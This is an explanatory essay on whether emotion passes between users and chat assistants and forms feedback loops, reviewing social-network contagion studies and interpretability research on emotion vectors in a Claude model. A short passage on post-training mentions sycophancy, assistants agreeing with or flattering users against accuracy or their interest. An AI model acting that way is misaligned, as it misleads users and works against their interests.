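# Emotional contagion between users and chat assistants, and whether it forms feedback loops

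## Emotional contagion, chat assistants and feedback loops: the basic ideas

Emotional contagion occurs when one party's emotion shifts towards another's because of exposure to it. Psychologists have mostly studied it between people, face to face. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are a newer kind of partner. They answer in fluent text, and their tone depends partly on the user's mood.

Suppose someone writes to an assistant late in the evening: "Third time I've asked. The spreadsheet is STILL broken and I present it at nine." The assistant answers: "Ugh, that's maddening, and the night before a presentation too. Let's go back to the formula in column D." The user's frustration has made the reply more exasperated. After reading it, the user may feel angrier, calmer because the complaint was heard, or no different. That reaction affects the next message, which the assistant also answers.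 The question is whether emotion builds up over such an exchange, dies away, or passes between the two so weakly that there is no real loop.

Research on human networks gives some reason to study emotional contagion between users and chat assistants. *Anger is More Influential Than Joy* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) found that on the Chinese microblogging service Weibo, anger correlated more strongly than joy between connected users, and the correlation was stronger between users who had more contact. Contact is one measure of tie strength, or how close two connected parties are. Other measures are reciprocity and shared friends.

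The definition of contagion excludes some similar cases. If the assistant finds the faulty formula and the user cheers up, the repair caused the change, whatever the tone of the message. Two passengers fuming about the same cancelled train may each be reacting only to the cancellation. Contagion also requires a change towards the other's emotion, so an angry message that frightens its reader doesn't count.

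### Emotion shown and emotion felt

Expressed emotion is the emotion that someone shows in words or voice. Felt emotion is what a person experiences and can report. A user has both, and the two can differ. An assistant expresses emotion in its text, and researchers can study feedback loops without deciding whether it also feels anything. They usually score a text by its valence, a single number for how positive or negative it is.

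Much of the literature does not separate feeling an emotion from expressing it, although the difference is large. *A critique of the crowd psychological heritage* quotes the usual definition in social psychology, the tendency to "catch" another person's emotions, with "catch" glossed as "experience/express". Goldenberg and Gross (2020), in *Digital Emotion Contagion*, define online contagion by expression alone, as people's displays of emotion becoming more similar to the displays they see. The well-known Facebook experiment on 689,003 users, which Social Work Today (2014) reported, counted positive and negative words in people's posts, so it also measured expression.

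The emotion people express can change while their feelings stay the same. People who write online reviews copy the negative tone of nearby posts, largely without noticing. Pelaez Martinez, Block and colleagues found that even satisfied customers do this, in *The Mimicry of Negative Valence in Online WOM* (word of mouth). A user whose messages turn curt after a curt reply may likewise have copied only the tone. Finding out whether the user's feelings also changed would require asking the user or measuring something other than the messages.

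### How people catch emotions from each other

The psychologists Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson set out the classic account of emotional contagion in 1994. *New Perspectives on Emotional Contagion* (Hatfield, Bensman and colleagues, 2014) restates their view that people in conversation automatically copy each other's faces, voices and postures, and that the copied expressions then affect what they feel. Someone who copies a frown, for example, feels a weak version of the emotion that usually goes with frowning. In this way, the two people's emotions converge. The evidence that expressions affect feelings includes experiments in which people exaggerated or muted their natural expressions. Those who exaggerated generally found films funnier and electric shocks more painful.

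The feedback step has since been challenged. In its most famous test, from 1988, people rated cartoons while holding a pen either in their teeth, which forces something like a smile, or in their lips, which prevents one. Those with the pen in their teeth found the cartoons funnier. Ras, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces*, report that seventeen research groups repeated the test and found no difference. Another team then recovered the effect, but only when no camera was filming the participants. *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022) tested 3,878 people in 19 countries and found that deliberately posing or copying a smile made them happier. Its results with the pen were less conclusive. Moving the face on purpose therefore probably does affect feeling, but the classic account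 needs this to happen unnoticed, and the evidence for that is weaker.

The link between copying an expression and catching the emotion is also looser than the theory suggests. Hatfield and colleagues discuss a 2001 study by Hess and Blairy in which women watched short clips of emotional faces. The women copied the expressions and caught happiness and sadness from them, but the copying did not explain why they caught those emotions.

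The rival account, social appraisal, holds that people treat another person's emotion as information about the situation. A passenger who sees a flight attendant look alarmed during turbulence concludes that the turbulence is unusual and becomes alarmed too. This doesn't require copying. The account also explains cases where the second person feels a different emotion, such as fear in response to anger, since another person's anger can signal danger. Hatfield's group argues that the target in such cases catches the anger for an instant before fear overwhelms it, but concedes that nobody has yet shown whether this brief anger occurs.

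Deng and Hu (2018), in *Matching Your Face or Appraising the Situation*, tried to compare the accounts. Thirty students watched animated faces turn happy or angry while electrodes recorded activity in the muscles used to smile and frown. The students reported catching both emotions, but while the smile muscle responded to happy faces, the frown muscle did not respond to angry ones. In a further experiment with 38 students, the face glanced towards or away from a blurred picture of two people before showing its emotion. An angry face that looked at the picture left viewers angrier than one that looked away (7.1 against 6.5, on a nine-point scale from very happy to very angry). The direction of the glance made no difference for happy faces. Deng and Hu conclude that happiness spreads mainly by mimicry and that anger needs appraisal.

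The half about anger and appraisal is more convincing. Students whose smile muscles moved more did not report more happiness, which doesn't fit well with mimicry. The frown muscle's signal barely changed for any face, so a recording fault could explain the missing frowns.

Appraisal also implies that the source should matter, because a trusted friend's alarm is better evidence than a stranger's. Most researchers think rapport and group membership affect contagion. Hatfield and colleagues share this intuition but admit that decades of their own experiments never showed it.

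### What gets through in text

Emotional contagion occurs through text, even though a strict reading of the classic account implies that it shouldn't, because text has no face or voice to copy.

In 2008, Hancock, Gee and colleagues paired 88 students for fifteen minutes of instant messaging (*I'm Sad You're Sad*). In about half the pairs, one student first watched a harrowing scene from the film *Sophie's Choice*, then listened to sad music and struggled with near-impossible anagrams while chatting. Their partners, who knew none of this, ended up in a less positive mood than partners in the control pairs (4.9 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale). The sad students wrote less, replied more slowly and used more sad words, but these were still under half of one per cent of their words. They used positive words about as often as the control group. A program that scores valence by counting words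 would therefore have missed most of what the partners picked up.

Cheshin, Rafaeli and Bos (2011), in *Anger and happiness in virtual teams*, used a stronger manipulation. They had 123 four-person teams negotiate over parts for about an hour by text alone. In most teams, one member was an accomplice who pasted in an average of more than forty prepared lines, either angry ("Your offer really makes me mad!") or cheerful. Everyone's mood worsened over the hour because the task was stressful. At the end, the negative-mood score was 3.6 out of 7 for teammates of an angry accomplice, 3.2 for teams without an accomplice, and 2.7 for teammates of a cheerful one. These scores are self-reports of felt emotion, and the teammates' own messages shifted in the same direction.

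Appraisal works almost as well through text as in person, since words can state what an emotion is about more exactly than a face can. A reduced form of mimicry may also occur. Cheshin and colleagues cite work showing that people who read the word "frown" slightly activate the muscles that frown, so reading could trigger facial feedback, if that effect is real. People also copy wording. In *Emotional contagion in online groups as a function of valence and status*, 235 students discussed a social issue by chat with a partner that was actually a scripted program, and mimicry helped transmit negative emotion to those whose partner had higher status. Emotion words might also bring similar feelings to mind. Hancock and colleagues looked for this effect, found weak correlations that could have been due to chance, and said they had not identified the mechanism.

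Conduct also conveys emotion. In the haggling teams, people judged an accomplice who contested every price to be angrier than one who accepted first offers, regardless of how the messages were worded. Cheshin and colleagues also conclude that a mismatch between words and conduct worsens people's mood. But that conclusion is uncertain because it does not fit their breakdown by condition, in which teammates of the cheerful accomplice who would not budge had the least negative mood.

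Even so, text probably transmits less emotion than a face does. Hatfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's judgements of someone else's feelings followed what that person claimed to feel, while their own feelings followed the person's non-verbal signs, which text mostly lacks.

A worried colleague may know something about the situation, but an assistant that sounds worried may only be repeating the worry in the user's last message. A user who notices this learns nothing about the situation from the assistant's tone, so appraisal should stop working on them. It should still work well on a user who mistakes that tone for an independent opinion.

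### Where an assistant's tone comes from

A chat assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Prediction alone links the tone of a reply to the tone of the message. In the forums, letters and scripts that models learn from, furious messages tend to get furious or grovelling answers, so a model that only continued text would produce similar answers.

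Post-training, which happens after a model has learned to predict text, gives the assistant its manner and rules. Developers typically train the model on example conversations, then have people or other models compare candidate replies, and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. The even, courteous, slightly cheerful voice of most assistants comes largely from this stage. Post-training can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes replies less accurate or works against the user's interest.

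The operator, meaning the company that puts the assistant into a product, writes instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A bank might ask for brief replies, for example, and a companion app for warm ones. The conversation so far comes after these instructions. The model normally processes the earlier messages again each time it replies, so an outburst in the second message is still part of the input at the tenth. Some products also have a memory, which stores notes about the user or passages from old chats and adds them to new conversations.

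Only the conversation and saved memory carry an individual user's mood, although training and the operator's instructions affect how strongly the assistant responds to anger. If a user without saved memory quarrels with the assistant and then opens a new chat, the quarrel no longer affects the assistant, but it still affects the user.

An assistant mirrors a user when its tone moves in the same direction as the user's. It can do this and still always be more cheerful than the user. Suppose valence is scored from −10 to 10, and the assistant replies at 0 when a user is at −6 and at +5 when the same user is at +4. The positive offset, the amount by which the assistant's tone is more positive than the user's, is six points in the first case and one in the second. The assistant has still mirrored the user, because its tone rose by five points when the user's rose by ten. The coupling, how much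 one party's tone moves for each unit of change in the other's, is one half.

Validation means telling the user, in whatever tone, that a feeling or judgement is justified. Suppose a user is furious with a sister over a will. The reply "You're right, this was a betrayal, and cutting contact would be reasonable" is calm but endorses the user's whole case. "Argh, how infuriating! But I think the will does allow it" shares the user's anger but rejects the judgement. A measure of tone would score the calm reply as the soothing one. It should soothe the user on the mimicry account, but on the appraisal account it may make the user angrier, because it confirms that the situation deserves fury. Validation need not be sycophantic, since the sister may really have behaved badly.

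### Loops, fast and slow

A feedback loop forms only if the user and the assistant each affect the other's emotional tone. If the assistant mirrors the user's every mood but the user is unaffected by this, their tones will still move together in the transcript even though there is no loop.

When both couplings exist, the effect of a disturbance depends on whether it comes back larger or smaller. Suppose the user starts 4 points below their usual tone and nothing else affects either side. If both couplings are one half, each side's tone moves half as far as the other's. The assistant's tone drops by 2 points, the user's next message is 1 point below normal, and the one after that is a quarter of a point below. This loop is damped, meaning the disturbance shrinks with each exchange. If the assistant instead matches the user point for point, and the user's tone moves one and a half times as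 far as the assistant's, the disturbance grows. The user's next message is 6 points below normal, and the one after that is 9 points below.

| User's distance below usual tone | First message | Second message | Third message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped loop (couplings ½ and ½) | 4 | 1 | ¼ |
| Amplifying loop (couplings 1 and 1½) | 4 | 6 | 9 |

In an amplifying loop, the emotional disturbance grows with each exchange, until it reaches the end of the scale or the user leaves the conversation. The emotion can be pleasant, as when two parties talk each other into excitement about a business plan. An overreaction on one side is not enough to produce an amplifying loop. If the assistant exaggerates the user's mood by half but the user picks up only half of what the assistant shows, a 4-point disturbance in the user's mood shrinks to 3 points after one exchange and 2¼ after two.

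All of that happens within a conversation, over seconds or minutes, with the model fixed. This is the fast loop, though saved memory can stretch it over weeks for one user. The slow loop runs through training and involves many users at once. Suppose the user with the broken spreadsheet clicks a thumbs-up on the reply that began with "Ugh". If enough people click the same way and the developer trains a later model on such reactions, replies of that kind become more likely for everyone. The fast loop runs on the couplings that the model and the user already have. The slow loop can change the assistant's coupling and its positive offset, so successive models could drift towards more mirroring even if every conversation settles down.

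## What studies of social networks found about anger, joy and close ties

If any emotion builds up between users and assistants, anger is the obvious candidate, mostly because of two studies of Weibo by a group at Beihang University in Beijing. Studies of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube have often reached different conclusions. All of this work concerns people reacting to other people.

### Anger among linked users

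In the first Weibo study, Fan and colleagues collected about 70 million posts and built a network from the roughly 26 million posted from April to September 2010. They linked two users only if they had reposted or mentioned each other at least 30 times, and left out people who posted less than once every two days. The network had 9,868 users and 19,517 links.

A program sorted the posts into anger, joy, sadness and disgust. It was trained on 3.5 million posts with emoticons, under the assumption that a post with an angry face expresses anger. Its average precision was 64.3%, so roughly a third of its labels were wrong.

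The team calculated the share of each user's posts that were angry over the six months, then paired the shares of every two linked users, for example 12% and 15%. The correlation for anger is positive if users with high shares tend to be linked to other users with high shares. A value of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation. The team repeated the calculation for the other three emotions.

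Anger had the highest correlation, clearly above joy, while sadness stayed below 0.15 even between directly linked users. Fan and colleagues then raised the threshold above 30 interactions, which left only pairs in closer contact. The correlation rose for all four emotions, reaching about 0.52 for anger but staying below 0.25 for sadness and disgust. Correlations also faded with distance, and users more than three links apart were hardly alike.

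People with more friends resembled their friends more closely. For users with about thirty friends, the correlation for anger was almost 0.85. Part of this pattern is probably statistical, because a figure pooled from thirty friends varies less by chance than a figure from one friend.

These numbers compare six-month totals, so they cannot show that one user became angry after another did. The 2013 preprint described the correlation as a measure of influence and presented it as evidence that anger could spread quickly. The 2014 version in the journal PLoS ONE more accurately calls it a measure of similarity, although the title still includes the word "influential".

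Another difficulty is that a repost repeats the original's words, and the team's own analysis of topics suggests that reposts counted among a user's posts. If so, two people who often repost each other would look alike simply because they share some of the same angry text, and the more they repost, the more alike they would look.

In that analysis of topics, keywords from the angry reposts pointed to anger about unsafe food, bribery, the demolition of people's homes, and disputes with other countries, such as a collision between Chinese and Japanese ships in September 2010. Sad reposts were often about natural disasters. Fan and colleagues think sadness had a low correlation because disasters happen only occasionally. If they are right, the news in 2010 partly explains the gap between anger and sadness.

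### Anger along weaker ties

In a later study by the same group, *Higher contagion and weaker ties mean anger spreads faster than joy*, Fan, Xu and Zhao (2018) analyzed 11.75 million posts that 92,176 users wrote between September 2014 and March 2015. From whom each user followed, they reconstructed what had arrived in the user's feed shortly before each post. They kept only posts that came after at least 20 others had arrived in that feed.

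In the hour before an angry post, the share of angry messages in the feed was about 2.1 percentage points above average. The excess of joyful messages before a joyful post was smaller, and sadness and disgust showed little excess. These differences shrank when the team looked back further than an hour. The team interprets this as influence that fades, but a short-lived news story would produce the same pattern.

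They then looked at which ties people used when they reposted an emotional message. They measured tie strength by shared friends, how mutual the reposting was, and how often one user had reposted the other before. On all three measures, angry reposts came through weaker ties than joyful ones. This could help anger spread further, because close friends tend to know the same people and a message that stays among them soon runs out of new readers, while a weak tie may carry it into a different group.

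To test the effect on speed, the team simulated an emotion spreading over the real Weibo network. In the simulation, the chance that an "infected" user *i* passes the emotion to a neighbour *s* is

p = γ · w(i,s)^α ÷ Σ w(i,n)^α

where *w* is the strength of a tie and the sum runs over all of *i*'s neighbours. The number γ sets how contagious the emotion is. The number α sets which ties it uses: strong ones if α is positive, weak ones if it is negative, and any tie equally if it is zero. The emotion spread fastest when α was about −0.5.

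The two versions of this work differ on where real anger falls on that scale. In 2018 the team fitted the model to the growth of real bursts of discussion, and negative values of α came up more often for angry bursts than for joyful ones. Fan, Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Weak ties strengthen anger contagion in social media*, instead matched the model to the ties along which people had actually reposted. With closeness measured by shared friends, the best-fitting values of α were both positive, at 0.1 for anger and 0.4 for joy. On these figures, joy spreads mainly between close contacts, while closeness makes little difference to the spread of anger. The second method is more direct because it uses the ties themselves. The 2020 version also leaves out the analysis of what users had seen before posting, so its argument about anger depends on ties and speed.

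The evidence on speed comes from 37 bursts in which anger dominated and 200 in which joy did. Between take-off and peak, the angry bursts grew by 2.7% of their peak volume per hour and the joyful ones by 2.0%. But the two groups involved different kinds of events. The team's examples are a celebrity scandal for anger and a National Holiday parade, which people expect, for joy. A scandal may spread faster because it is sudden, whatever emotion it provokes.

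### How both findings can hold

The first study found that people in closer contact are more alike in their anger. The second found that anger travels along weaker ties than joy does. Both findings can be true because the studies make different comparisons. The first compares close pairs with distant pairs, while the second compares angry reposts with joyful ones.

Suppose a user follows 10 close contacts and 90 distant ones, and each posts one angry and one joyful message. The user reposts 10% of the messages from close contacts, whether angry or joyful. The user reposts 5% of the angry messages and 1% of the joyful ones from distant contacts.

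| | Reposts from 10 close contacts | Reposts from 90 distant contacts | Distant contacts' share of reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Joy | 1 | 0.9 | 47% |

People are more likely to repost a message from a close contact, whatever emotion it expresses. But most reposts of angry messages come from distant contacts, because there are many of them and distance reduces reposting less for angry messages than for others. Distant contacts are common on Weibo, where Fan and colleagues found that only 8.3% of follow links were mutual. By contrast, the "weaker" pairs in the first study's main network had already reposted or mentioned each other 30 times.

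### Why similar friends need not have influenced each other

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, consider why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey's example might have inspired him. They might also have become friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges, or they might have met through a shared love of roller coasters, with the same taste for thrills leading both to jump. Or the bridge may be collapsing, so that jumping is safer than staying. Stopping Joey would also stop Ian only in the first case.

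The roller-coaster case is the hardest to rule out. It involves homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, where the researcher has not measured the similarity. Suppose Li and Chen are connected on Weibo. Li's angry posts last week are evidence that Li cares about corruption. Because people tend to follow others who share their concerns, Li's posts are also some evidence that Chen cares about it. If Chen does, Chen will probably post angrily next week. Li's anger therefore predicts Chen's even if Chen never reads Li's posts.

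Shalizi and Thomas prove that no analysis of such data can separate this from contagion without strong extra assumptions. Accounting for Chen's earlier posts doesn't solve the problem, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear. Researchers would have to measure the hidden concern itself, or at least the part of it that affects either whom people follow or what they post.

Shared events cause a similar problem, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding. People with ties to each other often live in the same place and follow the same news, so they get angry at the same time when a food scandal breaks.

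Both problems affect the Weibo results. In their preprint, Fan and colleagues shuffled the users at random, found that the correlations disappeared, and took this as evidence that emotion spreads between friends. The shuffle rules out chance, but the correlations would also disappear if they existed only because similar people choose each other. The later study's before-and-after design looks stronger, but it compares each user's feed with an average over all users. Someone who follows angry accounts and posts angrily all year will therefore seem "over-exposed" before every angry post. Comparing each user's feed with their own feed on other days would remove such lasting differences, though a breaking story would still affect both the feed and the user.

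### Experiments on Facebook, and rain

An experiment avoids both problems by randomly assigning what people see. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the Facebook study of 689,003 users, which ran for one week in January 2012. Facebook's feed left out some friends' posts that contained positive words for one group, and some that contained negative words for another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. For control groups, the feed left out a similar number of posts at random.

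Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues found no difference in strength between positive and negative contagion, even with such a large sample.

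The effects were tiny, partly because the feed was only one part of a user's week and posts hidden from it remained visible on friends' own pages. The result still shows that seeing emotional posts changes what people write. The experiment does not test the claim about anger, because it grouped all negative words together.

The study's participants had agreed only to Facebook's general data policy. The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* because participants might not have given informed consent or had a chance to opt out.

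In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) used rain as a natural experiment. Rain dampens people's mood but isn't affected by it, so if it rains in New York and the New Yorkers' friends in a dry city post more gloomily, the New Yorkers' posts are a likely cause. The team studied Facebook users in the 100 largest US cities over 1,180 days.

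A rainy day cut positive posts in a city by 1.19% and raised negative ones by 1.16%. Based on how friends in dry cities responded, each extra positive post led the writer's friends to produce an estimated 1.75 more positive posts. Each extra negative post led to an estimated 1.29 more negative posts, and the difference between the two estimates was too large to put down to chance. Positive posts also reduced the number of negative posts that friends wrote, and negative posts reduced the number of positive ones.

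The team checked whether friends were just joining in a conversation about the weather. Controlling for the number of weather posts barely changed the estimates. Future rain, which could not have affected anyone's mood yet, had no significant effect. Rain could still affect people in dry cities in other ways, such as through a cancelled flight or a washed-out match, but this is much better evidence of contagion than a correlation between friends.

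The figures of 1.75 and 1.29 are totals across all of a person's friends. For someone with a hundred friends, 1.75 posts is 0.0175 posts per friend. A total above 1 therefore doesn't mean that any two friends form an amplifying loop.

### Where positive emotion spreads more

In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) observed 3,800 Twitter users for a week instead of manipulating their feeds, citing ethical objections to manipulation. They compared users' feeds in the hour before each post with a baseline, a method that the later Weibo study adapted. Before a negative post, 21.6% of the feed was negative, against a baseline of 17.3%. Before a positive post, 38.9% was positive, against a baseline of 34.4%. The differences from baseline were almost the same, at 4.3 and 4.5 percentage points.

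Ferrara and Yang conclude that people adopt positive emotions more readily than negative ones. Among the users whose posts most often matched their feeds, positive matches were 3.96 times as common as negative ones. Among those who matched least, the ratio was 1.6. But positive posts were about twice as common as negative ones to begin with, so more matches would be positive by chance. Their baseline also pools everyone's feeds, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate contagion from homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves.

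Fan and colleagues can reply to results like these that sadness and disgust barely spread on Weibo, so a study that lumps all negative emotions together could miss a strong effect of anger. This is a reasonable objection to the Facebook, rainfall and Twitter studies, but it doesn't apply to two more recent studies that measured anger separately and still found that a positive emotion spread more.

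*Interplay between Emotional Dynamics and Network Structure on the Social Media Vent* (Takahashi and Tsugawa, 2026) analysed about a million posts by 29,454 users of Vent, a social network where people must label each post with an emotion. All seven groups of emotions, including anger, were more common than usual in the three hours before a post of the same kind. The largest increase was for "Positivity", a group of labels such as "hopeful" and "determined", at 1.607 times the baseline, followed by surprise at 1.283.

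Positivity was also the rarest group, with 5% of posts, so a small increase in percentage points produces a large ratio. If feeds had the same mix as posts, the increase would be about three percentage points. Sadness, with 27% of posts, would need a ratio of only 1.11 to gain as much. The later Weibo study reported differences in percentage points, so its ranking and Vent's are not directly comparable. Takahashi and Tsugawa also say that lasting differences between users, or events that affected many people at once, could explain their results.

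In *Quantification of Interdependent Emotion Dynamics in Online Interactions*, Luo, Sornette and Lera (2024) studied 92,412 messages from the live chats of 397 YouTube videos. They tried to distinguish between emotions viewers caught from each other and emotions they caught from the video. In their model, a chat message can arise spontaneously, in response to the emotion in the video's subtitles, or in response to earlier messages, whose influence fades with time.

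A joyful message directly triggered an average of 0.77 further joyful messages, while an angry message triggered only 0.25 further angry ones. However, the influence of negative messages lasted nearly twice as long. Joy was still more contagious in messages alongside political videos, even though anger and disgust strongly triggered each other there.

The model also estimates whether emotional feedback in a chat grows without limit. With all six emotions and their effects on each other included, each message led to an average of 0.80 new messages. An average above 1 would mean endless growth. At 0.80, a message prompted from outside the chat leads to about five messages in total, including itself, before the chain dies out.

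Joy's lead may be smaller than it looks. Luo and colleagues used a very broad category of joy that included optimism, anticipation, love and trust. They also relied only on subtitles for the content of the videos. If two hundred people cheer a goal, the commentary may capture some of the excitement, but the model could still attribute much of the cheering to earlier cheers rather than to the goal.

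Neither recent study reproduces the Weibo finding that anger spread more than joy. The best-controlled evidence, from Facebook, does not show that negative emotion in general spreads more, and in the rainfall study positive emotion spread further. Anger may well have spread more than joy on Weibo in those years, given what people there were angry about, but the evidence that it does so in human networks generally is weak. The dispute is also partly about what "spreading more" means. On YouTube, joy prompted more joyful replies, while anger stayed influential for longer.

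### Why counting words can miss a mood

Nearly all these studies infer emotion from text. In the Facebook research, a post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, so "not happy" would qualify. Ferrara and Yang's program handles negation, but they concede that it misses sarcasm and cannot distinguish sympathy from contagion. For example, a friend who writes "that's awful, I'm so sorry" may be sympathetic without feeling upset.

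Averaging over millions of posts reduces the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones. If Weibo users tend to express sadness in ways the program fails to recognise, sadness will seem to spread less than it does, however many posts the study includes.

Even a perfect reading of the text would measure only expressed emotion. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* reports only a low to moderate correlation between the sentiment of a person's posts over a period and that person's answers to emotion questionnaires. People post partly for effect and follow the habits of the platform. Kramer and colleagues wrote that their experiment led people to "experience the same emotions", but did not ask anyone how they felt.

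People can even calm down while expressing anger, and a count of their words would record only the anger. Fan and colleagues mention research in which visitors to "rant sites" said they felt relaxed immediately after posting something angry.

Word counts can also miss real contagion, as they would have in the messaging experiment by Hancock's group. People may also react by writing less or not at all. The Facebook users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3% fewer words than their control group, and word counts would miss any user whose mood dropped and who stopped posting altogether.

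Vent's labels avoid some of this because users choose them. The labels are closer to a report of what users felt, though they are still public. None of the large studies privately measured people's moods before and after they read a post.

### What the Weibo findings depend on

The anger on Weibo usually had a common target. Two users could be furious about the same bribe without being angry with each other, and agreeing about it may have brought them closer. Anger at the other party may instead be met with an apology or fear, so these results are of limited use in predicting what happens when a user is angry with a chat assistant.

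People on social networks also post to an audience. Fan and colleagues think that people reposted angry messages to show sympathy with victims and to criticise officials, and both make more sense in front of followers. One click passes on someone else's anger word for word, and each repost brings in new readers. The speed and reach of anger in the later study come from long chains of such reposts. These chains can't form within a private conversation between two parties, because there is no third reader.

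The finding about weak ties also depends on users having more than one tie. The team's formula divides the strength of one tie by the total strength of all the infected user's ties. With only one neighbour, this ratio is 1, so the chance of passing on the emotion is γ whatever the value of α. Closeness then has no effect in the model, and this is the case for a user alone with an assistant. The first study's result doesn't require several ties, because it compares pairs who interact a lot with pairs who interact less. That comparison could also be made for assistants, since some people use them far more than others do.

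## How a user's mood changes the assistant's tone

For a loop to exist, the user's mood must first affect the assistant's reply. Researchers have looked for this effect inside a language model, in screenshots from companion apps, and in questionnaires that models answered after reading distressing text. A user's emotion changes what the assistant writes, but the assistant often expresses a different emotion, for example by apologizing to an angry user. When the assistant's tone follows the user's, it appears to shift much less than the user's does, based on the best available figures.

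### Emotion vectors inside Claude

The most detailed look inside a model is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic studied its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and uses them to predict the next token. The researchers looked for patterns in these activations that correspond to particular emotions.

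The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories about a character with that emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics. They told Claude not to use the word itself or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said and thought.

The team then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations over all the stories for each emotion, skipping the first 49 tokens of each story because the emotion might not be apparent yet. From each emotion's average they subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left the pattern that sets, for example, fearful stories apart from other emotional stories. Finally, they removed the main patterns that also appeared in unemotional dialogues. The result is an emotion vector, which is active at a token when the activations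 there resemble it.

The 171 vectors differed mainly along two dimensions. The larger one had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The other roughly matched arousal, meaning how intense or energetic an emotion is.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, Sofroniew and colleagues varied only the dose of Tylenol that a user mentioned taking. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the reply and the "calm" vector became less active. The vectors also influence what the model writes. When the researchers added an emotion's vector to the model's activations, a technique called steering, the model became more likely to produce words for that emotion. They stress that none of this shows that Claude feels anything.

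### Copying the user or preparing a reply

When a user reports bad news, an active "sad" vector could reflect either the user's sadness or the sympathetic reply about to follow. To tell the two apart, the team wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a sensible reply. In one, the user has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. In another, the user complains that the last answer was useless, and in a third, the user plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours awake.

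The team measured the vectors at the full stop near the end of the user's message, and again at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of activations correlated at only 0.11. If the model had simply carried the user's emotion over, the correlation would have been close to 1. The "loving" vector was much more active at the colon than at the full stop in all eight cases, whatever the user's emotion.

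Claude then wrote the first 20 tokens of each reply. The activations at the colon correlated with those during the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the activations at the end of the user's message. So the model has already computed much of the reply's emotional tone before it writes the first word, and this tone can be quite different from the user's. For example, the reply to the cryptocurrency investor began, "I'm concerned about this decision."

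The figure of 0.11 is low partly because the team chose messages where the two emotions should differ. It is not an estimate of how much Claude mirrors users in ordinary conversations, where good news often gets a cheerful answer. The sample of eight messages is also very small. The correlation of 0.59 means that even in these cases, the user's emotion accounted for about a third of the variation in the reply's emotion. One reason may be that replies often start by acknowledging the user's trouble, as when Claude told someone who had lost their job, "That's a rough situation."

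The tone an assistant prepares for its reply can also mirror the user's. In another test, two versions of a user's message described an anniversary party in identical words, but one said the marriage had been "really hard" lately and the other said "really good". Just before the reply, the "happy" vector was substantially more active in the "good" version.

In that example the user's mood and situation changed together, and a struggling couple needs different advice regardless of how they feel. Another test, involving Tylenol, changes the situation but keeps the mood the same. A user says they feel great, reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active before the reply to the larger dose, which is life-threatening. The tone of the reply followed the situation the user described and went against the user's mood. This resembles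 social appraisal in people, who also react to what an emotion is about.

### The other speaker's emotion

Claude also represents the current speaker's emotion differently from the other speaker's. To show this, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, giving each a random emotion, such as an excited person talking to a melancholy assistant. They then extracted one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's.

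The two sets of patterns had almost nothing in common. For example, the pattern for "I am angry" was nearly unrelated to the pattern for "the other one is angry". The same patterns applied to both the user and the assistant, and also to dialogues between two people.

The model has separate patterns for its own anger and the other speaker's, so it can represent a user's anger without producing an angry reply. If it had only one pattern for both, reading an angry message would push it towards writing one. The team tested this by giving Claude a plain greeting and steering its reply with different emotion vectors. With the vector for its own fear, Claude wrote, "I don't know what to do." With the vector for the other speaker's fear, it wrote, "You're safe." With the vector for the other speaker's anger, it apologised. Some of the steered replies were barely coherent, so they illustrate the difference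 but don't measure it.

The team also checked which emotions of the present speaker lay closest to each emotion of the other speaker:

| Other speaker's emotion | Closest emotions of the present speaker |
|---|---|
| Angry | Sorry, guilty, docile |
| Afraid | Valiant, paranoid, vigilant |
| Nervous | Impatient, grumpy, irritated |
| Loving | Grief-stricken, heartbroken, overwhelmed |
| Proud | Amazed, surprised, thankful |

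An assistant that responds to anger with guilt has not caught the anger. Fear is less clear-cut, because "afraid" and "trapped" were also among the six closest emotions, which the team suggests may be a form of contagion. When the team steered with the vector for the other speaker's nervousness, Claude wrote, "Don't worry, I'm here to help." The similarities for nervousness had raised the possibility of an impatient reply, which could make a nervous user feel worse. But the similarities are modest, at no more than 0.36 on a scale where 1 means identical, so they are weak evidence about what the assistant will write.

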